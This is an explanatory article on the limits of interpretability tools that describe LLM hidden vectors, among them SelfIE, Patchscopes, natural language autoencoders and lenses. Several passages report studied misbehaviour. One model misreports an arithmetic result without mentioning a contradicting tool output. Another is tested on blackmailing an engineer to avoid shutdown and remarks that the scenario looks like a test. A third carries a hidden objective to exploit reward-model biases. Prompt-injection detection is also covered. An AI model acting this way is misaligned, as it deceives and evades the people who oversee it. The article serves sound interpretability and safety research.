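# Limits of reading abstract and context-dependent concepts from the hidden embeddings of large language models

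## How a model is asked to describe its own hidden vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. It holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. Papers call such a list an embedding, an activation or a hidden state; the term hidden vector covers all three. No label marks a number as standing for France or irony, so people need a way to turn the vector into something readable to find out what a model has computed halfway through a text.

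Older methods trained a small classifier for each property or converted the vector into a ranked list of single words. In 2024 two groups proposed putting the vector into a prompt and letting a language model describe it in a sentence. If the description is faithful, this can reveal concepts nobody thought to test for, including abstract ones, such as a motive or a moral consideration, and ones whose content depends on the surrounding text. A description is faithful if its claims come from the vector's content rather than from the habits or guesses of the model that writes it.

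### Tokens, positions and layers

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps one vector for each token's position in the sequence. That vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as a stored vector for the token and then passes through a series of processing steps called layers (GPT-3, for example, has 96).

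A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer ℓ performs two additions:

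$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first term, attention, is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. It cannot use later positions, so the vector at "bank" can include information from "river" in "the river burst its bank" but not in "the bank of the river". The second term, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately.

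The vector at one token's position often has space reserved for information about other tokens, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues dislike the name "embedding". The content also changes with depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) says that at the first layer the vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the prediction is based on those scores. The vectors in between are harder to read, and one would expect to find concepts there that are neither the input word nor the output word.

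### The SelfIE procedure

*SelfIE* (Self-Interpretation of Embeddings; Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) builds on the ability of chat models to summarise a passage when asked. It keeps the request for a summary but replaces the passage with a hidden vector.

The procedure needs two runs of the same model. In the first, the model processes the text under study, and the experimenter copies the hidden vector at some layer ℓ\* and position i\*. The second run uses a short prompt whose user message consists of nothing but a placeholder token, and the assistant's reply already begins with the words "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The second run proceeds normally up to a chosen layer k. There the experimenter overwrites the vector at the placeholder's position s with the copied one:

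$$\bar h_{s}^{\,k} = h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*}$$

The bar marks the second run. From layer k onward, the other positions can attend to the placeholder as if it held a message. The model completes the sentence token by token, and the same overwriting is repeated for each token. The procedure requires no training. Chen and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They repeated the placeholder five times and inserted the vector at layer 3.

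The target model produced the vector, and the reader describes it. In SelfIE they are the same network, which is practical because the reader already works with vectors in this format. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) warns that a network's advantage in describing its own vectors is a consequence of architecture and not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. A model's layers operate in their own representational space by construction, whereas a different model needs an extra alignment step.

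Chen and colleagues hypothesize that a vector from layer 60 can still be meaningful at layer 3 because every layer adds to one running sum, so the layers may share a common format. Their tests give this some support, but inserting the vector before layer 20 generally gave better answers than inserting it at later layers. This is possibly because a vector inserted late has too few layers left to influence the position where the model writes its answer.

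The paper's showcase examples involve fairly abstract content. For a physics question about syrup, the descriptions moved from "glittery" in early layers to thickness and then to viscosity. For a version of the trolley problem that the model had answered with a bare "Yes", a description mentioned majority opinion, and the paper suggests that the answer might have come from conformity. These examples are intriguing, but each is a single case, and there is no independent record of what the model computed to check the descriptions against.

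### Scoring each word

Language models tend to keep writing. Chen and colleagues noticed that the reader often ran on past whatever the vector had contributed, and they give the example of a description that reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector may encode all of this, or only the mountain, with the rest following from the reader's general knowledge once the name is on the page. To tell these apart they compute a relevancy score for each word:

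$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I,\, t_{<i},\, h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*}) \;-\; P(t_i \mid I,\, t_{<i})$$

Here I is the prompt of the second run and t<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the words already written. The first probability comes from a run with the vector inserted, and the second from a run that leaves the placeholder unchanged. If "Mount" has a probability of 0.6 with the vector and almost zero without it, its score is about 0.6. The score for "popular" is near zero because the text already contains "Mount Everest is a", so both runs give the word similar probabilities.

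The formula can mislead in two ways. A word may score low even if the vector encodes it well, because the preceding text already makes it likely, as "Mount" does for "Everest". More seriously, a wrong word can score high, because the score measures only how much the word depends on the vector. For example, an unfamiliar vector may disrupt the reader and make an irrelevant word more likely. The score therefore catches confabulation (a claim that neither the source text nor the vector supports) when the reader is only continuing its earlier words, but misses it when the reader misinterprets the vector.

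### The TextWorld test

For a quantitative check, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, which generates simple text adventure games, to produce 12,900 samples. Each sample had a description of a scene and some actions, an object from that description, and two possible states of the object, only one of which was true at the end. In one sample, the player stands in a bedroom and tries to open an antique trunk. The object is a wooden door, the true state is "closed" and the false state is "open". They took the vector at the last mention of the object and asked the reader about it.

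The reader's prompt gave it the topic by naming the object and both states, in random order, and told it to answer by "strictly choosing between" them. An answer counted as correct if it contained the true state. The comparison was with linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries, trained on up to 9,500 samples and tested on 3,400 others. The data were balanced so that a probe given only the object's name, or only the scene, could do no better than guess.

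SelfIE reached between 60 and 80% accuracy, with higher accuracy for vectors from later layers, and matched a probe trained on 100 examples. This was a respectable result in early 2024 for a method that needs no training. It is some evidence that the vector at an object's name holds the object's current state, and that an untrained method can sometimes read that state.

Guessing between two options is right about half the time, so an accuracy of 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, and 80% is three fifths. Chen and colleagues treat accuracy as information when they write that their descriptions recover 60 to 80% of the information about the object's state. If both states are equally common and errors fall evenly on them, the state contains one bit of information. An answer that is right 80% of the time then conveys about 0.28 bits, and one that is right 60% of the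 time conveys about 0.03.

The TextWorld test cannot support the claim in the paper's conclusion that SelfIE is "capable of interpreting any concept at any complexity". It covers physical states with common names, such as open and closed, and the prompt supplied those words. Nobody measured how often a freely written summary would have mentioned the door, or how often a description of a moral consideration was correct.

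Smaller models did worse on the same test, and much of the gap came from answers that ignored the instruction and named neither option. These made up 27.17% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers and 17.68% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, against 3.84% for the largest model. With those answers excluded, the small models came close to the large one. The information was in the small models' vectors, but the models often failed to report it.

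### Patchscopes, the general scheme

At about the same time Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, described a family of methods to which SelfIE belongs. Four things identify the vector under study: the source text S, the position i, the target model M and the layer ℓ. Five more define how to read it: the reader's prompt T, the position i\* in that prompt, a mapping f, the reader M\* and the insertion layer ℓ\*. The operation itself is one replacement,

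$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\,\ell})$$

after which the reader carries on as usual. The mapping f can leave the vector as it is, rescale it, or convert it into the format of another model. Several earlier tools turn out to be special cases, among them the lenses, which are fixed calculations that turn a hidden vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.

| Method | Reader's prompt | Mapping f | Insertion layer |
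|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | the source text itself | none | last |
| Tuned lens | the source text itself | learned linear map plus a constant | last |
| SelfIE | request for a summary | none | 3 by default |
| Attribute extraction | e.g. "The largest city in x" | none | every layer in turn |
| Entity description | three names with descriptions, then x | none | same as the source layer |

The entity prompt shows how a token's vector changes across layers. With the text "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, the last token's vector produced "Country in the United Kingdom" at the first two layers, a description of a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and a description of Diana herself, with dates, at layer 6. The vector incorporated information from more of the preceding words at higher layers.

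For attribute extraction, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the method with trained probes on twelve tasks using the model GPT-J. The method was significantly more accurate on six tasks and worse on one. The gap was sometimes wide, as in naming a company's chief executive, where the method scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the comparison favored the method, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared within 20 tokens for at least one insertion layer. This allowed many attempts per item, while the probe made one prediction and, on half of the tasks, had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing combined.

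An answer may include information that was not in the vector. If a vector that encodes "France" replaces X in the prompt "The capital of X is" and the reading model outputs "Paris", the city may have been in the vector, or the model may have retrieved it in its remaining layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues state that taking the vector out of its context keeps out any further information from the source text, but the reading model can still add its own knowledge. The method therefore shows only what the vector and the later computation produce together.

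The mapping f matters more than either group's default of leaving the vector unchanged would suggest. An ordinary language model has not been trained on prompts with a foreign vector inserted in the middle. Barez and colleagues consider this mismatch the main weakness of the untrained approach, since the model reading the vector may distort or lose much of its content. To measure this loss, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, took vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a Wikipedia topic, subtracted the average vector, and checked whether the resulting description was closest in meaning to the right topic. Untrained SelfIE succeeded for 1.3% of topics, while adding a trained mapping in front of the same frozen model raised this to 93.7%.

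The failures are hard to spot because the text stays fluent. One vector in Pepper and colleagues' study responds to program code that handles events such as mouse clicks. Untrained SelfIE described it as a small hill at one scaling, a device that detects events at twice that scaling, and a formal meeting at three times. The researchers say they picked the example for effect. Still, it shows that doubling a vector can completely change the subject of its description, and a user could not have told from the first description alone that it was wrong.

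### Represented, decodable, reportable

The Wikipedia topics are very concrete, and their vectors contained the content all along. A poor description therefore does not show that a concept is missing from the vector. Three terms help distinguish the possible reasons for a poor description.

A concept is represented in a vector if the vector differs systematically with the concept. It is decodable if a trained classifier can recover it. It is reportable if a reader states it when asked. Gurnee and colleagues use the word in a similar sense, for content that "can be put into words on request".

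Whether information can be decoded from a vector always depends on the decoder. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how different fields speak of representation, describes the standard test as training a simple decoder, often a linear one, and checking whether it can read out the information. A linear decoder can miss information that is in the vector. For example, if a concept is present exactly when two entries have the same sign, those entries fully determine whether it is present, but no weighted sum of them can separate the cases. Barez and colleagues explain that a very flexible decoder has the opposite problem, because it may compute the property itself from whatever else is in the vector, or even fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same decoder on random labels and check how accurate it still is.

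Even if a concept can be decoded from a vector, the model may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and recommend removing or changing the information to see whether later computation changes as expected. A description can therefore match the vector accurately and still mislead about why the model gave its answer.

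A second experiment by Pepper and colleagues shows that a model's descriptions of its hidden vectors can miss information those vectors contain. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model has to get from the book to Plato and from Plato to Athens, though Plato's name appears in neither the question nor the answer. For 500 such questions that the model answered correctly at once, the researchers searched the descriptions from every layer and position for the unstated name. Untrained SelfIE produced it at least once for 56.4% of the questions, and the version with a trained mapping did so for 91.0%. Linear probes found it for 85.6%. So for a large share of the questions, the probes and the trained version could recover the name, but untrained SelfIE never produced it.

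A model's report is also not reliable evidence of what the vector contains. If the vector encodes only "The Republic", the model reading it can still produce "Plato" from what it learned in training, just as it can produce "Paris" from "France". A linear probe is much less able to recall facts in this way, so its result suggests that the vector often did encode the name itself, though the report alone could not have established this.

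Any written description of a hidden vector raises three questions. The first is whether the concept is in this vector, or instead at another position or layer, or in the relation between several vectors. The second is whether the reader can extract it. This motivates trained readers such as those in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which treats Patchscopes as the untrained version of its own method. The third is whether the words convey the concept. Even a reader with full access to the content has to put it into a sentence, and for some concepts the available words may be too few or too coarse. Natural language autoencoders address this third question by rebuilding the vector from the text alone.

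## What one position and one layer leave out

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so it computes 32,000 hidden vectors for a conversation of 1,000 tokens, one for each token after each layer. SelfIE and similar methods describe one of these vectors at a time, but the model's next word depends on many of them through attention. If the model computes a result while processing a question, the result can stay in the vectors at the question until a later position uses it, and the vectors in between may never contain it.

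*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a likely case in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem, whose answer is 491, using a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The researchers read its vectors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one describes a vector and the other rebuilds the vector from the description. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and retrieved it later. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, and the model attended to them more strongly than to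 the tool's result.

The descriptions mentioned deception or an incorrect answer only at the token where the model misreported the result. Someone who read only the tokens just before it would have missed the discrepancy.

Other content persists for much longer. The same researchers studied five conversations in which the model answered an English prompt in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions named that language throughout much of the conversation, starting well before the model wrote any of it. A single vector chosen at random was much more likely to reveal the language than to reveal the arithmetic discrepancy.

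### How much one vector can hold

One might suspect that a vector omits things because it has no room for them, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. A hidden vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so it takes at most log₂(128,256) ≈ 17 bits to specify one of them, and about 17,000 bits to specify 1,000. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general bound on the number of tokens L:

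$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, b is the number of bits per entry and |V| is the vocabulary size. For Llama-3.1-8B the bound is about 3,860 tokens.

This assumes that the model can use every bit of every number. To find out how much it can use in practice, Kuratov and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and, for each text, adjusted a single input vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of book text with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For random words the limit was 792 tokens.

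They also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed:

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM+mem}}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions alone, and the second is the number needed when the model is also given the vector. The difference was about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words. These figures are close even though the books were twice as long, so the limit seems to be on the amount of unpredictable content rather than the length of the text.

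These 4,870 bits are only about 7% of the raw 65,536, but still far more than a description needs. Picking one concept from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, so 4,870 would be enough for more than 240 such choices. Lack of room therefore rarely explains why a concept is missing.

### Why optimised vectors are different

The experiment shows what an optimised vector can do, but a model may never produce such a vector when it reads a text. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a problem with the 99% criterion, which supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step. The remaining errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output, reproduction accuracy dropped from 99.1% to 0.4%. They then lengthened the target text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage. They still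 reached 1,438 tokens on average, so the large capacity is real.

However, the vectors interfered with the model's normal work. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Its score fell to 40.8% when the researchers put a vector that encoded the passage in front of the passage itself, even though the original words were still in the input. On the exam questions of MMLU, where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector did little harm. Blocking attention to the optimised vector in the first several layers restored the HellaSwag score but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. Tarasov and colleagues call the effect "brittle steering", meaning that the vector forces out a particular sequence of words without giving the model content that it can use flexibly.

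The vectors also seem to share no common code that a reader could learn. Equally good vectors for the same text could be nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. The researchers also tried to find one small set of directions that would serve many texts. With this set, each vector held 742 tokens for the 50 texts used to fit it, but only 8.7 tokens for new texts.

The number of tokens that can be recovered from one vector depends partly on the network that unpacks it. Qwen3-8B recovered 119 tokens using only its first layer, 625 using eight layers, and 774 using all 36. Similarly, when a reader turns "France" into "Paris", the result depends partly on the reader and not only on the vector.

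A natural vector comes from a single pass through the network. Because attention can retrieve earlier vectors, a model trained to predict text has little need to keep a full record of the conversation at every position. Even networks trained specifically to compress text in one pass can store only about ten tokens per vector without loss, according to Kuratov and colleagues.

Experiments suggest that much of the content of natural vectors reflects nearby text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a network to predict the vector at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B from only the last 12 tokens of text. It explained 64% of the variance, where 0% is no better than guessing the average vector and 100% is perfect. A reader that only describes the last few words can therefore account for most of the vector. The remaining 36% may still matter, and could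 easily include a belief about the whole conversation.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reconstruct the input text from hidden vectors. They then gave the reconstructed text to Llama-3.1-8B with a factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With text reconstructed from one token's vector, the model answered between a quarter and a third of the questions correctly, averaged over six types of question. With text reconstructed from the vectors at all positions, it answered 64% correctly, the same as with the original text. Together, the vectors had kept nearly all the information these questions required, while a single vector had lost much of it or held it in a form the network could not recover.

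### A suspicion that neighbouring tokens did not show

The clearest sign that a reader can miss a thought at nearby positions comes from an Anthropic safety test that checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer. The model plays an assistant that learns the engineer will shut it down and is having an affair. In some responses, the model wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their NLA to 50 randomly chosen tokens per response and flagged a response if any of the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing. This method flagged fewer responses than a grader that read only what the model wrote.

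Sampling explains part of the shortfall. If the suspicion takes up 40 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of those 40. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions of the tokens right next to the written suspicion did not express it.

They do not explain why the description omits the suspicion. The suspicion may have been absent from those vectors, since later positions could retrieve it from the written statement when needed. It may also have been present at another layer, or the reader may have omitted it even though it was in the same vectors. A linear probe trained to detect the suspicion could help separate these possibilities. A concept's absence from a description is weak evidence about whether the model represents that concept a few tokens away.

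### Steering a planned rhyme

Researchers can use steering to test whether a described concept affects what the model does. They add a vector to the model's own vector and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". A rabbit already appeared in the NLA's description at the newline between the two lines, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

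The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They used the NLA's second model to turn both versions back into vectors, and called the difference between them Δ. They then added this difference to the model's own vector at the newline, and nowhere else:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

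The factor α sets the size of the change relative to the original vector. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Still, the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the NLA may have rebuilt the vector imperfectly. A second experiment provides some evidence about the layer. The researchers replaced the direction of the newline vector with that of the vector rebuilt from the edited description, instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier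 work had located the planning.

So in Haiku 3.5 one vector was enough to redirect the rhyme if it came from the right layer. But the comparison is between different models as well as different layers, so the plan in Opus 4.6 may still be spread over several tokens. The researchers acknowledge that, because the edit's new description contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

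### Concepts that appear at some layers only

Layer choice made a larger difference in an experiment on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. The training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. An investigator who finds chocolate in an omelette recipe still has to discover the general objective behind it.

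An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. Earlier researchers, using a different method, had also failed to find features for reward-model bias at later layers, which makes it less likely that the later NLAs missed a concept that was there. The model may use the general idea to select a particular behaviour, after which later layers mostly represent that behaviour. If this is common, reading late layers will reveal specific concepts more often than the abstract ones that produced them.

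A concept can disappear even though each layer adds to the running sum, because a later layer can cancel an earlier addition or add so much else that the concept becomes hard to detect. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few learned components, on the vectors from every layer. For a given token, individual components were often active at only one layer, although the researchers had expected a component to remain active once it had appeared.

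Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with copies of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the words, including "snow" and "flag", an NLA revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. This NLA was trained only on vectors from layer 24, so the unfamiliar format of early-layer vectors should have made them harder to read. When the researchers injected a concept at layer 12, the same NLA also reported it more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

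Averages over many tasks hide these differences. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about hidden vectors, and found that the best single layer was 62% of the way through the model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports that a reader could learn from all six tested layers of Qwen3-4B, with a mild advantage for middle-to-late layers and the best scores at layer 27 of 36. A layer around two-thirds of the way through is therefore a sensible default but a poor choice for some concepts.

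### Reading more vectors

An obvious remedy is to give the reader more positions and layers. Bauer and colleagues tried this when asking an existing oracle why a model was about to backtrack, that is, abandon its current line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's vector and 2.10, still a low score, with the last 50. With about 20 vectors it matched an ordinary copy of the model that read the full text, and with 50 it did better. Its false claims also fell roughly in proportion to the number of vectors supplied.

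Extra layers helped less. On a set of tests where the original oracle scored 0.244, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 added 0.025, and supplying five neighbouring layers added 0.05. Better training questions alone added 0.066. Bauer and colleagues note that choosing one good layer gives most of the gain from extra layers, without the longer training that several layers require.

Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA the vectors from 28 layers at once. It became better at finding the six secret words and the injected concepts, and did about as well as before or better on their other tests. They then added a weighted summary of the vectors at all earlier positions. This helped the NLA identify the period in which a book was written, but made little difference on the other tests.

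The way an NLA learns may limit these gains. This one was trained to rebuild only the last position's vector at layer 24, so its training did not encourage it to mention information from other positions or layers that did not help with this. More input also makes it easier to copy the source text, which can help rebuild a vector without explaining anything about it. When another version received the vectors of 12 consecutive positions, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA.

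The other obstacle is compute. Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Describing the 10,000-token transcript at 32 layers would take about 160 million.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked which positions are worth describing. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every position in four sets of transcripts, and had a language model judge whether each description was about the threat under investigation. They then trained a simple classifier to choose 5% of the positions using only each token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message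 or the reply. The table gives the success rate as a percentage of the rate from reading every position.

| Threat in the transcripts | Positions with a relevant description | At least one found, 5% chosen by place | At least one found, 5% chosen at random | At least three found, 5% chosen by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions inserted into the input | 13–25% | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| A concealed secret word | 16–30% | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
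| Attempts to extract an access code | 68–86% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

In a fourth set, in which models lied, relevant descriptions appeared at only 1–2% of positions and the classifier retained 81.3%. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the lower figure to evidence spread over the whole conversation.

These savings are impressive, but they depend on knowing what to look for. The classifier learned from transcripts of the same kind in which every position was already labeled, so it would not help an investigator find a concept nobody had anticipated. The transcripts were also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens.

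The useful positions were often ones a person would skip. In three of the four sets, the researchers generally scored the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply higher than the message itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals. They could recover the aim of the fine-tuning before the model had generated anything, and the most informative positions came before the user's prompt. A model's general disposition may therefore be easiest to read at positions where the text has almost no content.

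Another way to save money is to average the vectors in a window of w positions and describe the average once. Bazzani and Mossing first scale each vector to length one:

$$\bar h^{(w)}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h(t-i)}{\lVert h(t-i)\rVert}$$

Averaging the vectors from several positions can make a concept easier or harder to detect, depending on how many of those positions carry it. If 16 vectors each contain unrelated material of length 1, pointing in independent directions, averaging reduces that material to a length of about 1/√16, or 0.25. A concept present with length 1 at all 16 positions keeps its full length, so it ends up four times as strong as the unrelated material. If the concept is present at only one position, it shrinks to 1/16, or about 0.06, which is a quarter of the length of the unrelated material.

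In the experiments, secret words showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, and they became steadily harder to recover as the window widened. When Qwen3-8B invented a piece of information that it could not look up, signs of the invention occurred throughout the invented passage, so a wider window made them easier to find until the window extended past the passage. An investigator who does not know how widely a concept is spread cannot choose the right width in advance and may have to try several.

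Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could detect when a misleading mark next to a wrong option had caused Qwen3-8B to choose it. Reading extra layers or earlier positions did not help, and neither did longer training. They suggest that the vectors may contain little information about whether the mark caused the choice. That depends partly on how the model would have answered without the mark, which the model had no need to compute.

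## Concepts that have no single word

A concept can be present in the vector under study and still be hard to read because the tool has no name for it. This problem is clearest with lenses, which output a ranked list of tokens instead of sentences. Lenses take little compute, and they leave less room for invention than written descriptions do because no language model composes the output. But a lens can only rank tokens in its vocabulary. Common words such as "red" usually have their own token, while many rarer words and nearly all phrases do not.

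### How a lens reads a vector

The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle-layer vector as if that layer were the last. It works well near the end of the model, where vectors are close to their final form, but in earlier layers it mostly produces meaningless fragments. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. In one prompt, the model had to work out that a description referred to Mars and then give the planet's colour. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

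In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens. It ranks tokens by how strongly a vector would, on average, push the model towards saying them, immediately or later in the text.

To derive it, take the vector h at layer ℓ and position t and add a small change δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position t. Through attention, it also shifts the final-layer vectors at later positions t′. For a small δ, the shift is approximately linear:

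$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes with entry j of the earlier one. Multiplying the shift by the unembedding matrix W<sub>U</sub> gives the approximate change in every token's score.

The Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to put the vector's content into words, and the particular use this prompt makes of that content. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency. They therefore average over 1,000 prompts p and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is not earlier than t. This gives one matrix per layer:

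$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,p,\;t,\;t' \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

To read a vector, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model always performs before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J<sub>ℓ</sub> is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Each token's direction is its row of W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub>, and the token ranks highly if the vector has a large component along that direction. The lens leaves out content the model doesn't tend to put into words, and its averaging can blur meanings that depend on context.

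On questions with a known but unstated step, such as "Mars" above, the Jacobian lens found the step more reliably than the other two lenses, even when averaged over only ten prompts. It also finds some quite abstract words. In safety tests of Claude models, these included "leverage", "manipulation" and "fictional", at points where the model had written nothing similar. So a lens can easily read an abstract concept if it has a common one-token name.

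### Names that take several tokens

"Prompt injection" is an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised one in a set of search results, the lens showed "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, and a person had to notice that they belonged together. Other names were split into less recognisable pieces. In a transcript about blackmail, the top entries included "black" and "ext", presumably from "extortion". For photosynthesis, the closest entry was "phot".

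Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 126 questions whose unstated step had a name of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens often placed one-token names in its top ten, but did so far less often for longer names. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help. A second method that can score whole words did about equally well at every length, so the longer concepts were in the vectors, and the lens missed them because it scores only single tokens.

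Some abstract concepts may not even leave recognisable fragments. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model can represent such a concept as a single direction that corresponds weakly to many tokens. They have some indirect evidence from experiments in which they swapped one concept for another inside the vector and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The swap failed mostly when the original concept's token direction was weak to begin with, as one would expect if the model were using a direction that matches no single token. But the model may also have answered without forming the concept at all, and nobody has measured how thinly abstract concepts are spread across tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also found positions where the top tokens made no sense to them. They do not know whether these tokens are noise, reflect concepts without a one-token name, or reflect content they failed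 to recognise.

### Vectors for whole phrases

One might try to read a phrase by combining the directions of its words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain why this fails. If v is the direction for a token, then

$$\tfrac12\,(v_{\text{black}} + v_{\text{hole}}) = \tfrac12\,(v_{\text{hole}} + v_{\text{black}})$$

The average for "black hole" is identical to the average for "hole black", because addition ignores order. It also contains nothing about gravity or collapsed stars unless one of the two words already does. Using only the first token is no better, since "black hole" and "black coffee" would then have the same direction. (A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts in it relate to one another, which is a problem even when every concept has a name.)

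A phrase therefore needs a vector of its own. The Template Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in an appendix, builds one from examples. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers run the model on these passages and average its vectors at the last position. They then compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

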